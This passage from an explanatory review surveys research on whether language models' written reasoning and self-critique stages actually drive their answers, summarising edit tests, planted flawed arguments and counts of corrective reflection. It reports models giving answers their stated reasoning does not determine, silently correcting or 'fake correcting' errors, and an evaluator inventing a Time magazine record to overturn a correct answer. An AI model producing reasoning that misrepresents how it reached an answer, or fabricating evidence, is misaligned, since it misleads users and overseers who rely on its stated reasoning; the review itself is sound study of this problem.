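Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with their full written reasoning than with none. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They then gave the models addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, so that they could control the difficulty directly. The models depended more on the written steps when the problems were longer, and larger models depended on them less than smaller ones did.

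These models are very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The trend with size is more useful, and it fits with newer models being able to do more without a chain of thought.

### A rubric that fixes the answer

Edits to free-form reasoning are hard to interpret because it is often unclear what answer should follow from the edited version. For example, rewriting one sentence of a legal argument may or may not change its conclusion. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the written structure. It is also the closest test so far of what a staged prompt does, because the prompt specifies the structure the model should fill in before it answers.

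They used four benchmarks:

- *RiceChem*: the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a rubric of six to eight true-or-false items, then gives a grade.
- *AVeriTeC*: the model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about a claim, then gives a verdict.
- *TabFact*: the model writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table, then says what the query returns.
- *CRUXEval*: the model traces the variables in a short Python function line by line, then gives the function's output.

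Suppose a rubric has three items worth 3, 2 and 1 points (an invented example, since the actual prompts give every ticked item one point). The model ticks the first two and writes a grade of 5. The researchers then untick the second item:

```
                      original    edited
item 1 (3 points)      true        true
item 2 (2 points)      true        false
item 3 (1 point)       false       false
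implied grade          5           3
```

Researchers show the model the same question and student answer, start its reply with the edited rubric and the words "Final grade", and let it fill in the number. The model should write 3 if it uses the rubric, but it may write 5 again if it bases the grade on the student's answer alone.

Write m for the original structure, m* for the edited one, C for the fixed rule, and y and y* for the model's answers before and after the edit. The two main scores are:

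```
consistency before the edit      = share of cases with  y = C(m)
consistency before and after     = share of cases with  y = C(m)  and  y* = C(m*)
```

The first score measures only whether the model's answer agrees with its own rubric. An ordinary reader can check only this agreement, and a model could pass by choosing a grade without using the rubric and filling in the rubric to match. The second score also requires the answer to change in line with the edit. In the example, a model that writes 5 before the edit and 3 after it passes both tests, while a model that writes 5 both times passes only the first. The difference between the two scores is the share of cases where the model passes only the first test.

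### How often the answer followed the edit

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and switched off reasoning mode in those that had it. The setup therefore resembles an ordinary model following a staged prompt without first writing a separate reasoning trace.

| Benchmark | Before the edit, average | Before and after, average | Gap | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, before and after |
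|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The averages here cover all 12 models, with gaps calculated before rounding. The paper gives average gaps of around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks, which matches the averages when Qwen3-235B is excluded.

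On the code traces, Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time. But it was both consistent with the original trace and followed the edit in only 16% of cases, or about 22% of those where it had been consistent. A reader of the original traces would have had no reason to suspect this. On the chemistry rubrics, the same model followed the edit in about 84% of the cases where it had been consistent.

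The small gap on TabFact is less impressive than it looks, because the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time on average, which left little room for consistency to fall.

The four tasks differ in how easily a model can answer without the structure. On AVeriTeC, models averaged 82% accuracy when they gave a verdict directly but only 61% when they had to fill in the checklist first, so imposed structure can evidently make answers worse. A chemistry grade is a count of ticked items, so a model can hardly get it right without deciding on the items somehow. On the chemistry task, the stronger models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points.

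Even on code, where a trace should be useful, a capable model can work out the output without it, because the function and its input remain in the prompt. Within the Qwen family, the larger models were better at predicting outputs but not much better at using the trace. Consistency before the edit rose from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.74 for the largest, while the score that includes the edit was 0.13 for the smallest and 0.16 for the largest.

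Models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct structure than one that repaired a wrong one. If the same were true of self-critique, that would be a problem, because a critique that corrects the reasoning is only useful if the answer then changes too. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could only make repairs where the model had got the structure wrong, and those were probably harder questions.

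### Three attempts to make the text matter

Somov and colleagues tried a firmer instruction, which is what most users would try first. It called the structured block "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense. They also tried *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to prefer the one that follows the edited structure over the one that keeps the old answer. The table gives Qwen-3 8B's consistency scores before and after the edit.

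| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Strongest instruction | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The instruction helped on one benchmark, hurt on another and did nothing on the other two. Some larger models responded much better on AVeriTeC, where Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but its accuracy also fell to zero. Even random guessing should get some two-way verdicts right, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse its replies. Adding "base your answer strictly on the stages above" might make a model do so, but users would have to test it on their own model and task.

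Preference training worked better overall, with one exception. On AVeriTeC, it raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and the consistency between its checklists and verdicts before the edit from 0.72 to 0.93. The score that includes the edit barely changed, and the model's verdicts were no more likely to follow an edited checklist.

In the third remedy, the model fills in the rubric and passes its list of ticks to an external program, which works out the grade instead of the model. This cut the gap to below 0.03 in most of the combinations of model and benchmark tested. The main exceptions were two small models on the chemistry rubrics, Gemma-2 2B (a gap of 0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which had trouble passing on the list correctly.

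This is the best of the three options for anyone who wants the answer to follow from the written stages. The program guarantees that the grade will drop if a teacher unticks an item. But this guarantee covers only the step from the ticks to the grade. It doesn't explain why the model ticked an item, and the model could still have chosen a grade first and ticked items to match.

### Unable to follow the text, or going round it

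The gap may arise because the models try to use the edited structure but can't carry out the final step, such as counting the ticks, or because they can carry it out but take the answer from the question instead. Somov and colleagues conclude that the first explanation is right, calling the gap "largely computational" and citing the success of the external tool. For the code traces, however, they cite the same success as a sign that the models had been bypassing the text.

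The tool result doesn't show which explanation is correct. Once a program computes the answer, the model no longer has to do the calculation and can no longer ignore the structure when it gives the answer, so the gap should shrink under either explanation.

Small models on the chemistry rubrics often gave grades that didn't match their own ticks even before any edit, which suggests that they were bad at counting. On AVeriTeC, the improvement from stronger instructions suggests that the larger models were bypassing the checklist. Qwen-3 32B had the same final step to carry out in both conditions, but it followed the edited checklist much more often when told to give it priority. It must therefore have been able to do the step in many of the cases where it hadn't.

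The code traces also look like bypassing, but of a fairly innocent kind. In one example, the function adds 1 to its input, 3, and doubles the result, so the correct trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, which would lead to 14. But the task is to give the function's output, which is still 8. A model that answers 8 has ignored a false statement and given the user the right answer. It also cannot explain this, because the reply has room only for the output.

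A failed edit test shows that the trace didn't determine the answer, so a reader would be wrong to treat it as the model's working. The failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model behaved badly. To find out whether models object to planted errors when they have the space, researchers have to let them keep writing.

### Edited traces in reasoning models

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, edited the reasoning of 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed it at the start of the model's reasoning trace, and let the model continue to its final answer. They then compared the result with a run without the inserted argument.

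They count an output as faithful if it is consistent and the planted argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. An output is consistent if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the text identifies what was wrong whenever it changes sides. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26.1%.

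Most failures were inconsistencies in what the model wrote after the planted argument. Often the model started with the flawed argument and ended with a different answer without saying what was wrong, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. A self-critique stage should prevent this kind of failure, since its purpose is to point out such errors.

The requirement that the planted argument have an effect is harder to defend. Under the formula, a model that points out the faulty step in the argument and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because it shows no effect. Most users would consider this response ideal. Such cases don't account for most of the failures, but they make the 49.7% figure somewhat too harsh.

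Models were least faithful on code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%), and most faithful on legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models return to the right answer in maths because there is only one, while legal questions allow them to accept a flawed argument. The planted arguments may also have been less convincing in maths and code. Human reviewers approved them in 13 of 20 judgements for code and 15 of 20 for maths, compared with at least 19 of 20 in every other area.

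Reinforcement learning seems to lower the score. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples reduced the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They point out that it mostly rewards correct answers and the right format, so it doesn't penalize a model whose trace and answer disagree.

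Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, found something similar by changing only the conclusion of the trace. They appended a different answer, with or without a supporting argument, and checked whether the final answer matched it. On the GPQA science questions, the match rate was 40.8% for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and 29.9% for a version of the same model given further reinforcement learning. The rate was 19.5% for QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning.

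A model that kept its old answer despite a contradictory last line may have been relying on the rest of the trace, which still contained the reasoning for that answer. These low rates therefore don't show that the models ignored their traces.

Another comparison by Xiong and colleagues is directly relevant to staged prompts in reasoning models, where the visible stages come after the trace. They asked for the final answer either immediately after the altered trace or after a visible explanation. On GPQA, five of the six models gave different answers in the two conditions between 29% and 51% of the time. In one case from an easier benchmark, the altered trace ended with option B. QwQ-32B answered B when it had to answer immediately, but A after writing an explanation. The visible explanation therefore affected the answer, which is mildly encouraging for staged prompts, although the altered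 traces contained an unusual amount to correct.

The researchers also inserted misleading steps in the middle of traces, for example by relabelling the answer options. They counted a trial as a success if the model either adopted the change and followed it through or openly rejected it and kept its answer. QwQ-32B succeeded 40% of the time when the step read like ordinary reasoning and 69% when it read like a revision of earlier work. Most comparisons went the same way, though the difference was smaller or absent in some other settings. A model might likewise attend more to a self-critique than to an ordinary stage, even when the critique is mistaken.

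### Copying the last line

An answer can also change with the text because the model copies it from there rather than relying on the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, worked solutions to school maths problems that ended with a sentence stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the sentence stating the answer and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by 4 points. The model was mostly copying the stated answer, but the first result alone would have suggested that the final steps of the calculation were crucial.

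In a harder test, every step of the solution was correct but the final answer was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion, so the problem mainly affects small models.

In a staged reply to the bat-and-ball puzzle, someone might change the last line of the "Logic" stage to "7 cents". If the model then answers "7 cents", it may have read only that number. Changing an earlier line, such as the equation, and deleting everything after it would better test whether the answer depends on the working.

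### When the answer depends on the text

Jia and Mu (2026) used this better procedure in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Benchmark | Model's normal accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
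|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The error carried through to the answer more often on benchmarks that were harder for the model. The edits on GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while those on the other benchmarks changed statements. But when Jia and Mu changed statements on GSM8K as well, the error still carried through only 6.5% of the time.

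They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the kind of edit. That seems too lopsided, because the kind of edit evidently matters too, at least on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. On that task, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while altered statements did so at most 24.2% of the time.

A model that finds a task easy is also better at spotting errors, so it might read the altered step and correct the mistake. It would then be using the text, even though the error didn't affect its answer. Jia and Mu tried to use a judge model to separate open corrections from cases where the model continued silently, without mentioning the error, but the result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Among the continuations that didn't end in a propagated error, the share classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two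 human annotators agreed with each other much more closely, and they found fewer open corrections than the main version of the judge did.

Xiong and colleagues' results seem to contradict the general trend, because their models mostly followed altered traces more on MMLU than on the much harder GPQA. Their MMLU questions all came from one subject, global facts, with items such as the percentage of Tunisians who hold some opinion. These need little reasoning, but a model that doesn't know the figure can't work it out, so it has little basis for rejecting an answer suggested by the trace. Jia and Mu found that altered steps did more damage on global facts than on any other MMLU subject, leading to wrong answers 53.7% of the time. The effect of altering a trace apparently depends on how well the particular model can answer without help, and a model may do badly even on a question that needs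 little reasoning.

With that adjustment, the evidence is reasonably consistent. Models use the written text most when they can't reach the answer without it. This was true of algebra problems and long sums in 2023, and it is also true of chemistry grades that depend on a rubric and of METR's hard hints, which models had to decode in writing. Reinforcement learning complicates this pattern because it seems to make models less likely to follow altered text, whatever the task.

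In a staged reply to an easy question, the stages may be correct but have nothing to do with the answer. The answer to a hard question is more likely to depend on them, so a mistake in the "Logic" stage is more likely to affect the answer, and checking each step is worthwhile.

A user can get a rough idea of whether the model needs the stages without editing anything. They can ask for only the answer, repeat the question in several new conversations, and compare the results with those from the staged prompt. If the answers are nearly always the same, the model didn't need the stages. If the answers given without the stages are scattered or wrong, the stages are probably affecting the answer. Lanham and colleagues made the same comparison across model sizes. With a reasoning model, the user also has to turn off the reasoning trace, because otherwise the model will work through the problem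 there.

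## Counts of how often self-critique changes an answer

The critique in a staged prompt should reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Researchers can check this by recording the model's answer before and after the critique and comparing both with the correct answer. A critique can *repair* a wrong answer, *spoil* a right one, or leave either unchanged.

These counts come from two settings. In the first, reasoning models review an answer in their reasoning traces without being told to, which they often do. In the second, researchers prompt the model for a critique, as in a staged prompt. Only the second applies directly to staged prompts, but the largest counts come from the first.

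### Reflection that nobody asked for

A reasoning model working on a maths problem often states an answer partway through its trace and then keeps checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what the extra checking achieves. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five maths benchmarks, ranging from the fairly easy MATH-500 to AIME, a hard school competition.

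To find the stated answers, they split each trace at its line breaks and had a language model mark every line that reached a candidate answer. The marking model didn't need to solve the problem, only to recognise what quantity the question asked for. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they looked at. A program then compared each candidate with the known answer. The text between one candidate and the next counts as one reflection, and its type depends on what happened to the answer. With the bat-and-ball puzzle, the types would be:

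| Successive answers | Type of reflection |
|---|---|
| 5 cents, then 5 cents | Confirmatory (right answer kept) |
| 10 cents, then 10 cents | Confirmatory (wrong answer kept) |
| 10 cents, then 5 cents | Corrective |
| 10 cents, then 15 cents | One wrong answer replaced by another |
| 5 cents, then 10 cents | Right answer spoiled |

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

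The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, not of wrong answers, so it understates how often models repair their mistakes. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. In 80, the first answer is right, and the model rechecks it five times. In the other 20, the first answer is wrong, and the model rechecks it twice, correcting 3 of the 20. Only 3 of the 440 reflections (0.7%) are corrective, but the model has repaired 15% of its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more on easier problems, where the first answer is usually right, which lowers the corrective share further.

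The method also misses every mistake that the model corrects before it first states an answer. If a model writes x = 0.50, corrects the slip and answers that the ball costs 5 cents, the count records only a right first answer.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used maths problems, and looked at the checks that two reasoning models wrote after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated earlier reasoning and added little. Checking was more common in the correct outputs of a newer model, MiniMax-M2, than in its incorrect ones, so its checks may be more useful, but this is only a correlation.

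Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), compared the first complete solution in a trace with the alternative solutions that the model wrote after it. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and on science questions from GPQA. Their percentages leave out the cases where the first and later solutions were both right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME, the remaining cases divide up like this:

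```
first right, later wrong     13.0%
first wrong, later wrong     79.9%
first wrong, later right      7.1%

share of wrong first answers repaired = 7.1 / (79.9 + 7.1) ≈ 8%
```

The chance that a wrong first answer stays wrong is about 92%. The paper uses the 79.9% for this chance, but that figure includes cases where the first answer was right. Across the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of the wrong first answers.

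In all ten combinations, the later solutions also replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that models' final answers were slightly more accurate than their first ones. The difference may partly arise because a model can write a wrong alternative and still submit its first answer. Kang and colleagues scored the submitted answer, so their result is better evidence of whether the extra checking helps, and it suggests that checking helps a little.

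### Critique that a prompt requests

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that models may fail to find the errors in their own reasoning, and that naive attempts at correction can make their answers worse. The models of 2023 are long out of date, and more recent results are mildly positive.

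*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) describes a simple version of self-critique. A small non-reasoning model solves a problem, critiques its solution and then writes a revised one. The critique prompt tells the model to say so if it finds no errors. The share of correct answers rose from 47.2% to 50.6%. This is a net gain, so the procedure could have corrected 4% of the answers and spoiled almost none, or corrected 15% and spoiled more than 11%.

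Bilal and colleagues tested how much the critique contributes. In their method, the model generates eight solutions to a problem. In each of four rounds, it rewrites, critiques and corrects every solution. The final answer is the most common one among the eight results. They then ran the method again without the critique, so the model had only the solution to work from when correcting it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a plain vote among eight unrevised solutions for comparison.

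| Benchmark | 1.5B model, plain vote | Revised, no critique | Revised, with critique | 7B maths model, plain vote | Revised, no critique | Revised, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
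| MATH-500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

The critique helped in nine of the ten comparisons, though often by very little. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the gains there amount to one or two problems. Nearly all of the small model's large gain on MATH-500 came from the rewriting. Revision without a critique raised its score from 29.4% to 55.6%, and the critique added another 2.4 points.

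Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique gives useful feedback and doesn't merely add tokens. Their comparison can't really show this, because removing the critique also removes its tokens. A fairer control would replace the critique with equally long text that doesn't assess the solution. They also found that individual corrections were noisy and that voting helped to suppress the bad ones. Somebody who uses a staged prompt gets only one reply, so if the critique spoils the answer, there are no other replies to outvote it.

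### An assistant and an evaluator in one reply

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, tested something very close to a staged prompt. One system prompt makes the model write four stages in a single reply: an analysis, a tentative answer, an evaluation and a final answer. The model writes the first two as a helpful assistant and the last two as a critical evaluator. A simple version of the evaluator just reflects, while three others apply lists of legal, ethical or psychological tools. The psychological evaluator, for example, looks for cognitive biases and overconfidence.

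Six ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama 4, answered questions from two benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages and three answer options, one of which is "Cannot be determined". TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong. The paper reports how many of each model's answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the table adds up these counts across the six models. Each row covers about 6,600 answers on BBQ and 4,900 on TruthfulQA.

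| Evaluator | BBQ: repaired | BBQ: spoiled | TruthfulQA: repaired | TruthfulQA: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64 | 14 | 66 | 23 |
| Legal | 111 | 66 | 158 | 42 |
| Ethical | 137 | 97 | 106 | 24 |
| Psychological | 206 | 306 | 222 | 62 |

The critiques corrected more answers than they spoiled in seven of the eight comparisons. The simple evaluator, which is probably the most like an ordinary "Self-critique" heading, changed whether the answer was right in only 1% to 2% of cases. It corrected roughly 12% of the wrong answers on BBQ and 4% on TruthfulQA.

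The psychological evaluator changed answers much more often, and on BBQ it spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. It repaired about a third of the wrong answers and spoiled only about 5% of the right ones, but about 90% of the tentative answers were right to begin with.

There is also good reason to doubt that this evaluator weighed each answer on its merits. On BBQ, 93% of the wrong answers it corrected and 96% of the correct answers it spoiled were changed to "Cannot be determined". It seems to have favoured the neutral option whether or not it was correct. In one example, the passage describes an unemployed neighbour with low vision and a neighbour with glasses who works as an engineer for a large tech company. The question is which of them works as a developer. The tentative answer is the engineer. The evaluator objects that engineers aren't necessarily developers, names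 the fallacy supposedly involved, and changes the answer to "Cannot be determined", which the benchmark counts as wrong. The critique is articulate and has a point, so a reader who saw only this reply might well be impressed by it.

An example that the paper presents as a success is more worrying. The question is which most recent US president *Time* magazine had never chosen as its Person of the Year, and the tentative answer is Gerald Ford. The evaluator calls for careful checking, then writes that *Time*'s records show Ford as its choice for 1974 and changes the answer to Donald Trump. *Time* actually chose King Faisal of Saudi Arabia in 1974 and Trump in 2016, so the evaluator replaced a correct answer because of a record it had made up. If the scoring counted this as a repair, some of the other repairs may also be doubtful.

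The instructions for a later critique can also affect the first answer. Li-Chen and colleagues gave the models 480 harmful requests and had GPT-5 judge whether the replies complied. Among the DeepSeek-V3 replies that followed the four stages, 73% of tentative answers and 9% of final answers complied when the instructions called for an ethical evaluator. With a simple evaluator, the figures were 32% and 26%. The ethical version gave safer final answers, but much of its apparent improvement came from a worse draft. Four of the six models showed this pattern to some degree, and two showed the opposite. The "before" answer in a staged reply therefore isn't necessarily what the model would have answered without a critique stage, and comparing it with the final answer can exaggerate what the critique achieved.

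### Rescuing answers already known to be wrong

Chen and colleagues report a far better result for requested critique. They collected 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had given a wrong answer and its own checking had failed to fix it. They cut off each reasoning trace just after the first wrong answer. Then, using instructions and worked examples, they asked the model to identify what had caused the result, consider what would have happened under different choices, and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

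This is good evidence that reasoning models can correct many mistakes they normally leave uncorrected. It probably overstates what a critique stage would do in ordinary use, for three reasons.

All 62 answers were wrong, so the critique could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A model could have scored well on this test by simply discarding every answer and trying again.

The prompt may also have revealed to the model that its answer was wrong. The paper describes the instructions without quoting them, so it's unclear whether they stated this outright. But asking what caused a failure implies that there was one, and worked examples in which the first answer is always wrong would imply the same.

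Finally, a single attempt at checking had already failed in these cases. Since models sample their text at random, a second attempt with no special instructions would also have succeeded in some of them. Chen and colleagues don't report such a control, so it is unknown how much of the 69% comes from the richer reflection.

Suppose the prompt really did repair 69% of all wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 87% of the older AIME problems in their dataset, which leaves 13% to repair:

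```
gain from repairs         = 13% × 0.69  ≈ 9 points
break-even spoiling rate  = 9 / 87      ≈ 10% of right answers
```

The prompt would improve accuracy as long as it made fewer than about 10% of the right answers wrong. On the easier MATH problems, where the model was right 96.3% of the time, the limit would be below 3%. The psychological evaluator made 5% of right answers wrong on BBQ, so this requirement isn't trivial.

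Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to alert it to an error early in its reasoning, with mixed results. They sorted the responses into three groups. In a true correction, the model fixes the error. In a refusal, it denies or ignores the error. In a fake correction, it makes superficial edits to the text but continues with the same faulty logic.

| Where the signal came | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
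|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The model was good at fixing mistakes while it was still working on its first solution, but very bad at it once it had moved on to alternatives. A critique stage comes right after the first solution, as the intervention by Chen and colleagues did, so these figures don't settle how well the model would correct mistakes at that stage. Since the researchers signalled the errors, the figures also don't show how often the model would falsely claim, unprompted, to have corrected a mistake. Such claims are a serious problem for anyone who reads the stages as an account of the model's reasoning.

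### What an unchanged answer can mean

It is tempting to go from "reflection rarely changes the answer" to "reflection is only for show". But a sound check of a right answer changes nothing either. Imagine three critics who each review the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

| Critic | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
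| Approves everything | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Changes one answer in ten at random | 9 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 10 |

The perfect critic and the random critic both change 10% of the answers, so the number of changes is almost useless for judging how well a critic checks answers. It is more informative to measure how often a critic rejects wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

Kang and colleagues' "over 90% confirmatory" figure therefore isn't strong evidence against unasked reflection by itself, since it combines right and wrong answers that the model kept. The low repair rates that follow from Jiang and colleagues' figures are much stronger evidence, because they cover only wrong answers. The simple evaluator's repair rates of 4% and 12% are the same kind of evidence against requested critique.

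A model that fails to correct an error may still have checked its work. If it misread the question, for example, it can carefully redo the whole calculation and get the same wrong result. To distinguish this from a critique that would approve anything, a researcher could write two "Logic" stages for the same question, one correct and one with an error in the working. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, one would conclude 5 cents and the other 10 cents. The model would critique each version in a separate conversation, with the same prompt and no hint about which version it had. If it rejected the flawed versions more often over many questions, it would be doing at least some checking. Equal approval rates would suggest that its critiques were not responding to the errors.

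A critique could also identify an error without affecting the answer. A researcher can test for this by changing "the working is correct" to "the second step is wrong" in the critique and checking whether the final answer changes. Measurements of the model's internal activations can also show whether the model detects errors that the critique doesn't mention.

Kang and colleagues removed reflections in two experiments. In the first, they took traces that had reached the right answer more than six times and ended with it, cut them off at an earlier candidate answer, and asked for a final answer. It matched the candidate at the cut in over 99.5% of cases, so the remaining checks weren't needed to keep the answer from changing. However, a good check would have approved most of these answers anyway. In the second experiment, they stopped the reasoning on benchmark questions once it had produced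 a few plausible candidates. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, so some of the later reflections had helped.

To see how much an approving critique should raise a reader's confidence, suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, and its critique rejects 8% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The 8% is the highest repair rate from Jiang and colleagues' figures.

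```
right and approved      = 70%
wrong but approved      = 30% × 0.92 = 27.6%
right, given approval   = 70 / (70 + 27.6) ≈ 72%
```

The approval justifies raising the reader's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 72%, but a paragraph that ends "I have checked this and found no errors" tends to sound far more reassuring.

### Training models to critique

Training can also improve critiques. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models critique their own solutions, kept the critiques that proved correct when checked against the known answers, and trained the models on those. The training data could include critiques of both right and wrong solutions, which should discourage a model from objecting to everything. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the reflections. The most important scoring criterion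 was that a reflection must not call correct steps wrong or incorrect steps right.

A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after training on critiques and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own correct solutions instead gave 59.1%. These scores are for ordinary answers, so they don't show how many mistakes the reflections corrected.

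Wang and colleagues count a reflection that rightly confirms correct reasoning as effective, so they don't treat every unchanged answer as a failure. Their measure, the share of reflection keywords that appear in correct responses, is much cruder than that definition. If a model wrote "wait" equally often in right and wrong responses, the measure would equal the model's accuracy, even if writing the word had no effect. The measure rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the same model, more than accuracy did, but it can't show that the individual checks were sound.

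In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues train a single model to alternate between reasoning and critique at every step, with rewards for both. They describe the resulting traces as more interpretable, though that doesn't necessarily make them more faithful.

A training experiment by Kang and colleagues gives reason to be careful about crediting any of these gains to self-correction. They trained two ordinary models on reasoning traces cut off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on traces with six candidate answers gave accuracy 4.05 percentage points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

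## Experiments that use self-critique to make explanations more faithful

A model can also use self-critique to revise its explanation without changing its answer. People who use staged prompts for transparency probably care more about faithful explanations than about a few points of accuracy, and one experiment supports their hope that self-critique can help.

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested a method called SR-NLE on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model goes through four steps, each with its own prompt:

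1. *Answer.* The model picks an option without explaining it.
2. *Explanation.* The model sees its answer and explains it, ideally in two short sentences.
3. *Feedback.* The model or a program produces feedback on the explanation.
4. *Rewriting.* The model rewrites the explanation to take account of the feedback.

Rewriting happens three times, but the answer stays the same throughout. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback:

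- *Free-form critique*: the model assesses whether the explanation accurately reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. A "Self-critique" heading would usually produce something like this.
- *Self-ranked words*: the model ranks the words in the question by how much they helped it choose, and the top five become the feedback.
- *Measured words*: a program picks the five words. It uses either attention weights, which indicate how much the model drew on each word while writing the answer, or integrated gradients, which estimate how much each word contributed to the answer.

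### The word-insertion test

The test works like a hint test with a single word as the hint. Wang and Atanasova took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. In ECQA, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in e-SNLI, it classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o wrote 20 variants of each question, each with one added adjective or adverb. Only the 2% to 15% of variants that changed the model's answer counted. For those, a program searched the model's explanation for the added word.

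In an invented example, the model has to say whether "A woman walks her dog in the park" implies "A woman is exercising her dog". It says yes, but changes its answer to "neither" if the first sentence becomes "A woman walks her dog slowly in the park". If it explains that a walk isn't necessarily exercise, the explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't contain "slowly", though "incomplete" would be a more precise word.

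The table shows how many explanations out of 100 left out the word that had changed the answer, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | After one rewrite | After three rewrites | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation, no critique | – | 54.81 | – |
| Most typical of 20 explanations, no critique | – | 49.74 | 5 |
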